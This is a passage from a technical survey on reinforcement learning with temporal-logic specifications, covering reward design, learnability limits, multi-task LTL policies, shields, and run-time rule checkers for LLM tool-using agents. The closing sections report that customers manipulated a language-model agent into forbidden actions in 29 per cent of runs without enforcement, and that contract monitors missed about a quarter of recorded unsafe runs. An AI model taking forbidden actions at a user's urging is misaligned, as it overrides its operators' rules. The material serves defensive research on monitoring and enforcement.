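1. Software translates the formula into the automaton, which starts in its initial state.
2. At each step, the policy network receives the agent's observation s and the automaton state q, and chooses either a physical action or a jump.
3. After a physical action, the labelling function reports which propositions now hold, and the automaton moves accordingly.
4. If the automaton enters an accepting state (or, in some versions, takes an accepting transition), the agent gets a reward.
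5. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the expected discounted reward.

Nobody has to construct the product of model and automaton, because the agent simply encounters pairs (s, q) as it moves. The input q supplies the memory that the robot in the wet-patch example needed at the junction. In Q-learning, a common algorithm for step 5, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, q, a) of the discounted reward that follows action a. After each step it moves this estimate towards

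r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, q′, a′),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and (s′, q′) is the next pair. In large problems a deep network stores the estimates.

The difficult part is choosing the reward. The obvious choice, a reward of 1 at every visit to an accepting state, can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen infinitely often and can try either a risky door or a safe corridor. It gets through the door with probability 0.2, after which it is in the kitchen at every step, and otherwise it is stuck forever. The corridor always leads to a loop that passes through the kitchen every tenth step, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. Yet with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected return, counting from the first visit, is about 10.5 for the corridor and 20 for the door. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because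 the ratio of the door's return to the corridor's rises towards 2.

*Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) lists this constant reward as technically flawed. It also reports an error in a reward of the kind that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014. Their scheme, one of the first, rewards the good states of a Rabin automaton and penalises the bad ones.

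Two later schemes avoid the problem by making the total reward independent of how often the agent visits accepting states. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes both. In the scheme that Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues published in 2019, each visit to an accepting state ends the run in success with a small probability 1 − λ. A run with infinitely many visits therefore ends in success with probability 1, however rare the visits are. But a run that makes ten visits and then fails still gets some undeserved credit, about 0.096 if λ is 0.99 and 0.010 if λ is 0.999.

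The other scheme, from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (the paper with the nursery robot), uses two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. A run that visits only accepting states has a value of exactly 1. With γ_B = 0.99, the loop through the kitchen has a value of 0.92 when γ = 0.9999 and 0.999 when γ = 0.999999. The risky door has a value of 0.2 in both cases, so the agent learns to take the corridor. In general, a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ approaches 1.

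Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, generalised this to a family of rewards and discounts. They prove that for any formula and product MDP there are parameters for which the best policy for the reward is also the best for the formula. As with the earlier schemes, the theorem does not give the values of these parameters.

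### Why discounting can mislead

As in the neuro-symbolic games, discounting can favour a quick, risky route over a slow, certain one. Suppose the agent has two actions. Action A reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails forever. Action B always reaches the goal, but takes 20 steps. B is the right choice for the formula F goal, because it satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for A. But if the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 for A and 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 for B, so even a perfect learner with unlimited experience would choose A.

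B is worth more only if γ¹⁹ is above 0.9, so γ has to be above about 0.9945. This threshold depends on the numbers in the example. If A succeeded with probability 0.99, or if B took 200 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.9995. The designer cannot work out the threshold, because these probabilities and durations are unknown, which is why the designer is using reinforcement learning. Alur and colleagues report that in practice researchers pick a large default value for γ.

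No fixed value of γ is always large enough. With γ = 0.999, A again earns the higher discounted reward once B takes 107 steps or more. Alur and colleagues fix a small set of states and actions and the task of reaching a goal, and prove that for every discounted reward there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest reward is not the one most likely to reach the goal. The proof covers rewards that depend on the agent's entire history, so a more complex reward function would not avoid the problem. The theorem holds because discounted reward depends almost entirely on the early part of a run, and the transition probabilities can always be chosen so that success comes later.

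Setting γ extremely close to 1 also makes learning slow. One alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run, which does not depend on how long the agent takes to start earning reward. If the agent earns 1 at every step after reaching the goal, A averages 0.9 and B averages 1. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal and for staying safe. For "infinitely often", they prove that it fails if the reward depends only on the labels and a finite memory, because frequent visits with some risk can have a higher average than rare but certain ones. The robot preferred the risky door for much the same reason.

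They left open whether a reward that also depends on the states and actions could work for all of LTL. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can if the reward has finite memory. They illustrated why memory is necessary with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that never visits the station gets the same long-run average reward as a car that visits once, because the two behave identically after the visit.

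Their construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The reward machine selects a set of minimal accepting loops in the product, each with a single action per state, and gives a reward of 1 at every step on which the agent keeps to one of them. The ten-step loop through the kitchen then yields 1 per step instead of 1 per visit, so its average reward is 1, compared with 0.2 for the risky door. The full construction does not require the designer to know which transitions are possible.

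Le and colleagues also prove that an agent can learn the best policy for such a reward by approximately solving a series of discounted problems. This settled another open problem from the 2021 paper, whether any algorithm can learn optimal policies for LTL without extra knowledge. However, the result holds only as the amount of experience goes to infinity, so it gives no point at which the designer can stop training and be confident that the policy is nearly optimal.

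### What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

No algorithm can do better than that for most formulas. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) explains why with two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal and which to the dead end.

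Until the agent has left g at least once, it has no information about which environment it is in, and any choice is a guess. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

N = log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For 95 per cent confidence, that is about 230 samples if p is 0.01, 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. It does not help if the agent can restart from any state it likes.

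Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula whose truth cannot be settled within a fixed number of steps, including F goal and G ¬unsafe, two of the simplest formulas in the language. For these formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the required accuracy. Such a guarantee is possible for "stay safe for the next 100 steps", because its truth is always settled within 100 steps.

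They also ran several published algorithms on the two environments, including those of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and repeated each run many times. The number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy in 90 per cent of runs rose steeply as p fell.

Alur and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion for safety requirements. The cause there is that tiny changes in the environment can have drastic effects. Suppose a robot waits forever on a floor. It stays safe with probability 1 if the floor never gives way, but eventually falls with probability 1 if the floor gives way once in a million steps on average. A thousand uneventful steps are almost equally likely in both cases. Discounted rewards are learnable because such differences barely affect them. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for falling, the weak floor lowers the robot's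 expected discounted reward by only about 0.0001.

These theorems are compatible with DARSY's guarantee, which also rests on finitely many samples, because DARSY guarantees only that its certified lower bound is valid, not that the policy is close to optimal. In the environment with two exits, if no sample left g, its lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal would be 0, which is valid but uninformative. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 learning algorithm by Ashok and colleagues with the same kind of best-effort guarantee. It returns a policy with a bound on how far it is from optimal, and that bound can be as large as 1.

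Stronger guarantees require the designer to know more about the environment, which is difficult for a robot in an unfamiliar building. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, 230 samples are enough in the example above. A 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues uses such a minimum probability to guarantee a nearly optimal policy for LTL. Another from the same year, by Fu and Topcu, requires the designer to know how long the system takes to settle into a steady state. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) established nearly optimal sample sizes for returning to certain states infinitely often under a constraint. These sample sizes depend on structural properties of the MDP, and the agent must be able to sample any state and action. The extension to omega-regular requirements remains open.

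The designer can also change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that the scheme with two discount factors is learnable from finitely many samples once both factors are fixed. However, the guarantee then applies to the discounted value instead of the formula. In the example with actions A and B, with γ fixed at 0.99, it would guarantee that the agent learns to choose A.

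### One policy for formulas it has not seen

All of these schemes train a separate policy for each formula. Since about 2021, several groups have trained a single network that takes the formula as an input and can follow new formulas without retraining. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) describe the usual training loop. Each episode starts with a random formula, which the agent receives as part of its input. The agent gets a reward when the formula's automaton enters an accepting state.

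For a single formula, the network can receive the number of the current automaton state. This doesn't carry over to a new formula, because state 3 of one automaton is unrelated to state 3 of another. The methods differ mainly in what they give the network instead.

LTL2Action, published by Vaezipoor and colleagues in 2021, rewrites the formula after every step to keep only what remains to be satisfied, a technique called progression. For example, ¬green U (yellow ∧ F blue) requires the agent to reach yellow without touching green and then to reach blue. When the agent enters yellow, the formula becomes F blue. If it enters green first, the formula becomes "false". In the wet-patch example, stepping in water adds the condition ¬goal U carpet to the original formula, which records the same information as the automaton state "owing". A graph neural network, which processes nodes and the links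 between them, takes the formula's syntax tree as input and passes a summary to the policy.

The network therefore has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually" mean. Jackermeier and colleagues add that the method can't handle tasks that continue forever. Progression never reduces GF kitchen to "true", so the agent would never get a reward.

DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) uses the automaton to handle the temporal operators. It searches for paths from the current automaton state to a cycle through an accepting state, and turns each path into a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal specifies what to reach next and what to avoid on the way. For the formula above, the sequence is "reach yellow, avoid green" followed by "reach blue". The network receives the whole sequence. If there are several possible sequences, the agent uses its trained value network to estimate which is most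 likely to succeed from its current position, but nobody has checked this estimate as a certificate.

GenZ-LTL, by Guo and colleagues (2025), gives the network only the current subgoal and treats what the agent must avoid as a hard constraint. The network therefore has much less to learn. With four colours, one to reach and any number of the other three to avoid, there are 32 possible subgoals but more than 33 million sequences of five subgoals. A network that has learned all 32 can in principle work through a formula of any length. However, the agent cannot prepare for later subgoals. If a task is to reach a room and then leave it, and one of the doors locks behind the agent, an agent that sees only the current subgoal has no reason to prefer the other door.

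RAD-embeddings, from a 2024 paper by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, gives the policy network a summary of the entire automaton. It first trains a separate network to represent combinations of deterministic finite automata as vectors, then trains the policy with these vectors as input.

StructLTL, by Jackermeier and colleagues, keeps DeepLTL's sequences but describes each subgoal by a short Boolean formula. DeepLTL lists the combinations of propositions that would complete a subgoal, and this list can get long when many propositions can hold at once. For example, four of the sixteen combinations of a, b, c and d might complete a subgoal: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both b and d. The formula a ∧ ¬c describes all four. A network that has learned separately to achieve a and to avoid c has some chance of doing both together. StructLTL also uses attention to let later subgoals influence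 how the agent pursues the current one.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot among coloured zones, where all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that required planning ahead, StructLTL succeeded in 92 to 94 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 78 to 89 per cent and GenZ-LTL in 49 to 65 per cent. On the five other finite tasks in that environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded about as often as StructLTL and usually took fewer steps.

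In a simulated warehouse, one task was to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B. StructLTL succeeded in 95 per cent of runs and DeepLTL in 67 per cent. A simplified version of GenZ-LTL succeeded in 6 per cent, but the full version relies on hand-designed processing of the robot's observations that doesn't apply in the warehouse. After training on combinations of at most two propositions, StructLTL achieved success rates of 77 to 97 per cent on combinations of three, and DeepLTL achieved 4 to 78 per cent.

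Two other papers relax different requirements. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer translation from LTL in which each automaton state carries structured information about the remaining task. The agent can build the automaton as it goes, which helps with formulas whose complete automata would be very large. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) trains multi-task LTL policies when the labelling function is unknown.

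### How often trained policies succeed

Until recently, each group tested its method in its own few environments. SpecRLBench provides 19 environment variants for comparing methods. In "Letter", an agent moves on a grid of letters. In "Zone", a robot drives or walks among coloured regions, and in "Arm", a robot arm reaches for regions in three dimensions. Guo and colleagues used the benchmark to compare LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that searches the automaton for a promising series of subgoals.

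The experiments used two groups of formulas for tasks that end after finitely many steps. The familiar formulas came from the same distribution as the training formulas, and the unfamiliar ones were mostly longer. The last column of the table gives the share of runs on unfamiliar formulas in which the agent broke a safety condition. Runs that neither succeeded nor broke a safety condition ran out of time.

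| Method | Environment | Success, familiar formulas | Success, unfamiliar formulas | Violations, unfamiliar formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Letter | 59% | 1% | 23% |
| | Zone | 58% | 4% | 40% |
| | Arm | 37% | 0% | 53% |
| GCRL-LTL | Letter | 76% | 66% | 10% |
| | Zone | 85% | 63% | 11% |
| | Arm | 90% | 82% | 17% |
| RAD-embeddings | Letter | 91% | 79% | 11% |
| | Zone | 92% | 69% | 15% |
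| | Arm | 96% | 75% | 2% |
| DeepLTL | Letter | 83% | 70% | 3% |
| | Zone | 84% | 71% | 13% |
| | Arm | 98% | 95% | 2% |
| GenZ-LTL | Letter | 98% | 94% | 0% |
| | Zone | 98% | 96% | 1% |
| | Arm | 100% | 100% | 0% |

LTL2Action's collapse suggests that a network does not reliably learn what the temporal operators mean from sample formulas. GenZ-LTL did best throughout. Guo and colleagues also developed GenZ-LTL, and Jackermeier and Abate developed both DeepLTL and StructLTL, so each group's method did best in its own tests. The results don't contradict each other, though, because in SpecRLBench reaching one region does not make another disappear, so an agent loses little by ignoring later subgoals.

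These percentages are measured frequencies, so a success rate of 93 per cent is a very different kind of evidence from a certified lower bound of 0.93. Each percentage is an average over five separately trained networks, with 100 runs per network. If one network makes no violation in 100 independent runs, the Clopper-Pearson method gives 99.9 per cent confidence only that its true violation rate is below about 7 per cent. That limit applies only to the simulator, starting positions and formulas in the test.

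Discounting may account for some of the violations. In Letter, the methods trained with γ = 0.94, a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for touching something they had to avoid. A guaranteed success ten steps later is then worth 0.94¹⁰ = 0.54. A shortcut with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of a violation is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so an agent that only maximises this reward should take the shortcut. GenZ-LTL's hard constraint avoids this trade-off.

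The differences were larger on tasks that continue indefinitely. When the agent had to keep returning to certain places while avoiding others, GCRL-LTL violated the safety condition in 56 per cent of runs in Letter and 46 per cent in Zone. DeepLTL did so in 37 and 34 per cent, and GenZ-LTL in 3 and 4 per cent. These figures come from finite runs, although the formula requires safety forever. If GenZ-LTL's rate of violations in Zone stayed constant over time, about a third of runs ten times as long would include a violation.

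Harder formulas and environments lowered performance further. In Letter, success rates fell for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL as the number of consecutive subgoals rose from two to ten. When the agent also had to avoid more letters at once, even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often, although it still had the fewest violations. When Guo and colleagues moved from a simple planar robot to a wheeled one and then to a four-legged one, success rates fell and violations rose. The same happened when they replaced range readings with camera images, limited how far the agent could see, let the zones move, or applied the formula to the whole robot arm instead of only its gripper. Learning is attractive because it can handle many dimensions and raw images, but policies failed more often under these conditions.

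Guo and colleagues also tested policies trained for a single robot in an environment shared by several robots. A central program split the formula into subgoals for each robot and tracked overall progress. The tests ignored collisions.

| Task for several robots | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goals | 60% | 63% | 80% |
| Shared goals, such as meeting in one region | 44% | 51% | 69% |
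| Mixture of both | 63% | 57% | 80% |

Shared goals were hardest for all three methods. The robots could not communicate, so one could not delay its arrival until another was ready. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends learning from unseen formulas to groups of robots that must coordinate explicitly, for both finite and infinite tasks.

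## Enforcing the requirement while the agent runs

Even GenZ-LTL, the most reliable method in SpecRLBench, sometimes violated the safety condition. Designers who use enforcement assume that a trained network will sometimes select bad actions. They leave the network unchanged and synthesise a small component, the shield, that blocks dangerous actions while the agent runs.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) argue for this using the example of an autonomous car. Rules such as stopping at red lights are easy to write in temporal logic, whereas a passenger's preference for a quick but smooth ride is easier to learn from rewards. They therefore synthesise a shield only for the rules, using a coarse model of the surroundings. A shield that keeps a delivery robot off the stairs requires the robot's position and a model of how it can move, but not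 its camera images or the size of its network. The guarantee holds from the first step of training, and it still holds if the designer later replaces the network.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the network, where it provides a list of permitted actions to choose from, or after the network, where it replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. In both cases the shield intervenes before the agent acts, whereas a certificate monitor raises an alarm only once enough evidence has built up.

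### The shield as a safety game

Shields enforce safety requirements, such as "never enter the stairwell". Every trace that violates a safety requirement has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. Some safety requirements need memory, such as Alshiekh and colleagues' example that whenever a valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. As in the classical procedure, an automaton supplies the memory, and the designer combines the automaton with the model of the surroundings.

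Synthesis then treats the surroundings as an opponent. The agent chooses an action, and the opponent chooses any next state that the model allows for that action. The agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The game does not use probabilities, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one.

Suppose a robot can move back or forward between five places in a building. The landing is wet, so the robot may slip if it tries to back away from there.

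| Place | Back leads to | Forward leads to |
|---|---|---|
| hall | hall | corridor |
| corridor | hall | landing |
| landing | corridor or top step | top step |
| top step | landing or stairwell | stairwell |
| stairwell (unsafe) | – | – |

The algorithm starts with all the safe places and repeatedly removes those from which the opponent can force the robot out of the set:

W₀ = {hall, corridor, landing, top step}

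Wᵢ₊₁ = the places in Wᵢ with at least one action whose every outcome lies in Wᵢ.

The first round removes the top step, because either action there can end in the stairwell. The second removes the landing, because either action there can end on the top step. The corridor stays, because going back always leads to the hall. Nothing changes after that, so the winning region is W = {hall, corridor}. Each round before the last removes at least one place, so the computation always finishes.

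The shield permits an action if and only if all its possible outcomes lie in W. In the hall it permits both actions, and in the corridor only "back". A filter that blocked only actions that might immediately lead into the stairwell would let the robot continue to the landing and then the top step, where no safe action remains. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

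*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, describes the shield as the maximally permissive winning strategy of the game. Any policy that uses only permitted actions is safe, and any other action gives the opponent a way to win. The shield therefore interferes only as much as it must to guarantee safety. However, the model must include everything the real surroundings can do. If the corridor floor can also be wet and the model leaves this out, the region W is wrong.

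### Shields that tolerate some risk

In many systems every action carries some risk. If the robot could slip anywhere, however rarely, the winning region would be empty and the shield would have nothing to permit. A probabilistic shield uses an MDP instead of an opponent and permits actions whose risk stays below a threshold δ. The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · η(s′),

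where the sum runs over the next states s′, and η(s′) is the smallest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′ that any policy can achieve.

Suppose that backing away from the landing succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes the robot to the top step. Backing away from the top step succeeds with probability 0.5, and otherwise the robot falls. The smallest achievable risk is then about 0.026 from the landing and 0.51 from the top step. With δ = 0.01, the shield keeps the robot off the landing, as the classical shield did. With δ = 0.05, it lets the robot visit the landing but not go forward from there.

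*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that does this computation for every state and action and passes the result to the learning algorithm as a mask. In a grid world with slippery ground beside lava, the shields used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the threshold determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. In another test, an adversary could catch the agent. A shield with δ = 0, which assumed the worst possible adversary, let the agent learn its task quickly because the agent did not have to learn to escape by trial and error.

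A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. If the robot visits the landing 100 times, every visit passes the test with δ = 0.05, yet the robot has about a 93 per cent chance of falling at least once. Also, no action on the top step meets the threshold, so the shield has to allow the least dangerous one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) develops shields that guarantee a safety probability. It compares them with the classical shield and two threshold shields on safety and on how much freedom they leave the agent. The tests use small grids in which an agent can slip into a pit or a delivery drone can crash.

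All these shields need the transition probabilities, which the designer often does not know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates them from sampled transitions by learning a robust MDP, and builds the shield on that. Like an interval MDP, a robust MDP allows a set of distributions for each action. If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the method also needs a lower bound on the probability of any transition that exists. The same kind of extra knowledge makes some LTL objectives learnable.

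*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model while the agent trains and by default recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Early in training, when there is little data, a shield based on worst-case assumptions has to block many actions, including some of the exploration that would improve the model.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence that shields help learning as well as safety when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot experiment. On small datasets, shielded methods consistently beat the same methods without a shield. In one comparison, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. This is probably because a learner with little data cannot estimate the value of actions accurately, and the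 shield prevents some of the worst mistakes. With enough data, both versions generally performed similarly, so the shield did not prevent near-optimal behaviour in these benchmarks. A shield could do so elsewhere. For example, if the robot's parcel were on the wet landing, the classical shield would make the delivery impossible.

### Why blocking cannot make the agent reach a goal

Now suppose that the parcel is in the corridor and the requirement is F corridor. A robot that chooses "back" in the hall stays there, and if it does this forever, it violates the requirement. But after any number of these steps the robot can still go forward, so the trace so far has no bad prefix and the shield doesn't block anything.

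A deadline changes this, because "reach the corridor within ten steps" is a safety requirement: any violation can be detected after ten steps. A shield with a step counter would permit "back" nine times and then only "forward". But a shield can enforce a deadline only if the agent can be certain of meeting it. If "forward" succeeded with probability 0.9 at each attempt, a robot that kept trying would eventually reach the corridor with probability 1, but it could not be certain of meeting any deadline.

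To ensure that the agent reaches a goal that has no deadline, the component must permit only actions that make progress towards it. The component must therefore contain a policy for the task, which a shield does not provide.

### Optimising within a certified set of inputs

In April 2026 Riccardi and colleagues published a method that guarantees progress while leaving the agent some of the freedom it has under a shield. It starts from an interval MDP on a grid of cells, as in abstraction of neural dynamics. Normally each abstract action stands for one control input, such as a particular steering angle and speed, so the policy leaves nothing to decide while the agent runs. In this method, each abstract action stands for a small set of inputs around a central value.

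The probability interval for moving from one cell to another runs from the lowest to the highest probability over all states in the starting cell and all inputs in a given set. Robust dynamic programming then picks one input set for each cell and gives a certified lower bound λ on the probability of reaching the goal safely. This bound provably holds whichever inputs the agent chooses from the permitted sets, because the adversary in the interval MDP already accounts for the worst input in every set.

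In the robot example, such a policy might permit any speed between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second towards the corridor. Unlike the shield, it would not permit waiting in the hall. It forbids many safe actions because its permitted sets all come from one policy that makes progress.

An online optimiser chooses among the permitted inputs to reduce a cost such as energy. Riccardi and colleagues use model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input of the plan and then plans again. The optimiser works with a simplified model of the dynamics. Errors in this model can raise the cost but cannot break the bound, because every input still comes from the permitted set. If the optimiser finds no plan, the agent can apply any input from the set. A neural policy could replace the optimiser if it also chose only permitted inputs, although the experiments did not include one.

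The tests used reach-avoid tasks, with 100 simulated runs for each setting. The cost function combines distance from the target with control effort. A radius of 0 gives the ordinary policy, with one input per cell. The car has two inputs, so it has two radii.

| System | Radius of the input sets | Certified bound | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a point mass pushed along a line) | 0 | 0.999 | 141.2 |
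| | 0.1 | 0.992 | 137.5 |
| | 0.5 | 0.898 | 124.8 |
| Mountain car | 0 | 0.991 | 192.8 |
| | 0.1 | 0.987 | 91.0 |
| | 0.2 | 0.744 | 92.4 |
| Car in 3 dimensions | 0 | 0.997 | 1,770.7 |
| | 0.15 and 0.3 | 0.992 | 1,729.7 |
| | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.121 | 1,909.2 |

The mountain car's cost fell by more than half, while its bound fell by less than half a percentage point. The three-dimensional car's cost fell by only about 2 per cent. The ordinary policy ignores cost, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

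Making the sets slightly larger cut the bound for the three-dimensional car from 0.992 to 0.121 and also raised the cost. Riccardi and colleagues found a similar sharp drop in the bound on each system and recommend the largest sets that avoid this drop. The optimiser is also slow. On a laptop, each decision took less than a second for the double integrator but about seven seconds for the mountain car.

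### Requirements on the order of tool calls

Agents built on language models act by calling tools, such as functions that look up a purchase or issue a refund. Many of their requirements concern the order of these calls. A customer service agent, for example, must authenticate a customer before it reads the customer's records. Each call may be harmless by itself, so a filter that checks each call separately cannot enforce the rule.

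Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C with a language for such rules. It has five basic forms, which designers can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

- Before: every call to one tool must come after a call to another, as with reading and authenticating.
- After: every call to one tool must have a later call to another, as with opening and closing a file.
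- Seq: the session must contain a call to one tool and a later call to another.
- Forall: every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- Exists: at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

The conditions can refer to call arguments, the results of earlier calls and data that the tools hold. The full rule for reading an order requires that authentication succeeded and that the authenticated customer owns that order. Plain LTL cannot directly compare values from different calls because its propositions are only true or false.

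When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the session and translates the record and the rules into first-order logic. An SMT solver then checks whether the extended session has any continuation that satisfies all the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete only the words of the rejected call, but a commercial model behind a web interface has to regenerate its whole response. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead.

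Kamath and colleagues prove that if a session complied with the rules before a call, it still complies afterwards. A session complies if some continuation of it would satisfy the rules. For example, a session with a file still open complies because the model can still close it. If the model stops before doing so, Agent-C can only record that the session ended in error.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which another language model plays the customer. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules, and utility is the share that it also completed correctly.

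| Tasks | Model | Conformance, model alone | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, model alone | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Qwen3-32B | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| | GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |
| | GPT-5 | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |

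The theorem already implies full conformance, so the utility figures are more informative, and they show that the rules did not stop the agents from doing their work. Part of the gain in utility follows from how it is defined, because a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure. The improvement was small for the two stronger models and large for Qwen3-32B. AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, achieved slightly higher utility (39 per cent) with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, but only 79 per cent conformance.

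In 17 further retail tasks, the customer tried to get the agent to take a forbidden action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the action in 29 per cent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C's checks and repeated attempts raised the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Contracts for agents

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write requirements as contracts in LTLf. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee may be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the checker reports a broken assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

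The basic propositions are tests, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool, how often it has called it, or whether an amount exceeds a limit. In one example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed 42 dollars. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of 50 dollars, the checker blocks the call before it executes and returns an explanation to the language model.

The checker, ContrAgent, updates each formula by progression after every call, as LTL2Action does, so the computation needed for each check does not grow with the length of the session. Each formula could in principle be converted into a finite automaton instead.

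Blocking has the same limit here as in the robot example. If every refund needs a confirmation at some later time, the checker cannot rule out a confirmation until the session ends. Xiao and colleagues have the checker remind the agent of unfinished obligations at the end and record a failure if the agent does nothing. If the confirmation must be the very next call, the checker can reject every other call, but the agent can still stop without confirming.

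The contracts were tested on SOPBench, in which an agent has to follow a company's written procedure in seven kinds of customer service. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model and 40 tasks of each kind. The procedure permitted some customer requests and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
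| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Another language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The contracts were about as safe as the language-model checker but refused far fewer legitimate requests. The difference grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks, compared with 100 per cent under contracts. When a weaker model replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98 per cent.

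But in the same paper, Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by various models, and the contracts flagged only about 75 per cent of them. They attribute the missed runs to gaps in what the contracts cover rather than to errors in evaluating the propositions.

### Checking a call is not synthesis

The designer of a classical or probabilistic shield synthesises it by solving a game or an MDP, which yields a permissive policy that accounts for everything the environment may do later. Riccardi and colleagues also use synthesis to compute a set of policies with a common bound. Agent-C and ContrAgent only check actions, all of which come from the language model, and they have no model of how tools and people respond.

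The difference matters when the agent depends on someone else. Suppose every cancellation must be followed by a refund, and every refund needs a manager's prior approval. The agent proposes to cancel an order before asking the manager. Agent-C permits the call because the agent can still comply with both rules if the manager approves the refund. If the manager refuses, the agent cannot finish the session without breaking a rule. A shield computed from a game would treat the manager as the opponent and block the cancellation until the manager had approved the refund.

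ContrAgent's check is weaker still in its timing. It reports a violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which Xiao and colleagues note can happen some time after compliance has become impossible.

The wider literature on language-model agents also emphasises checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that run-time monitoring was the most mature form of enforcement, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. VeriGuard, one of the systems reviewed, comes closer to synthesis because it generates a policy program, verifies it before deployment and then uses it to filter the agent's actions. This approach requires a finite policy that the designer can specify in advance.

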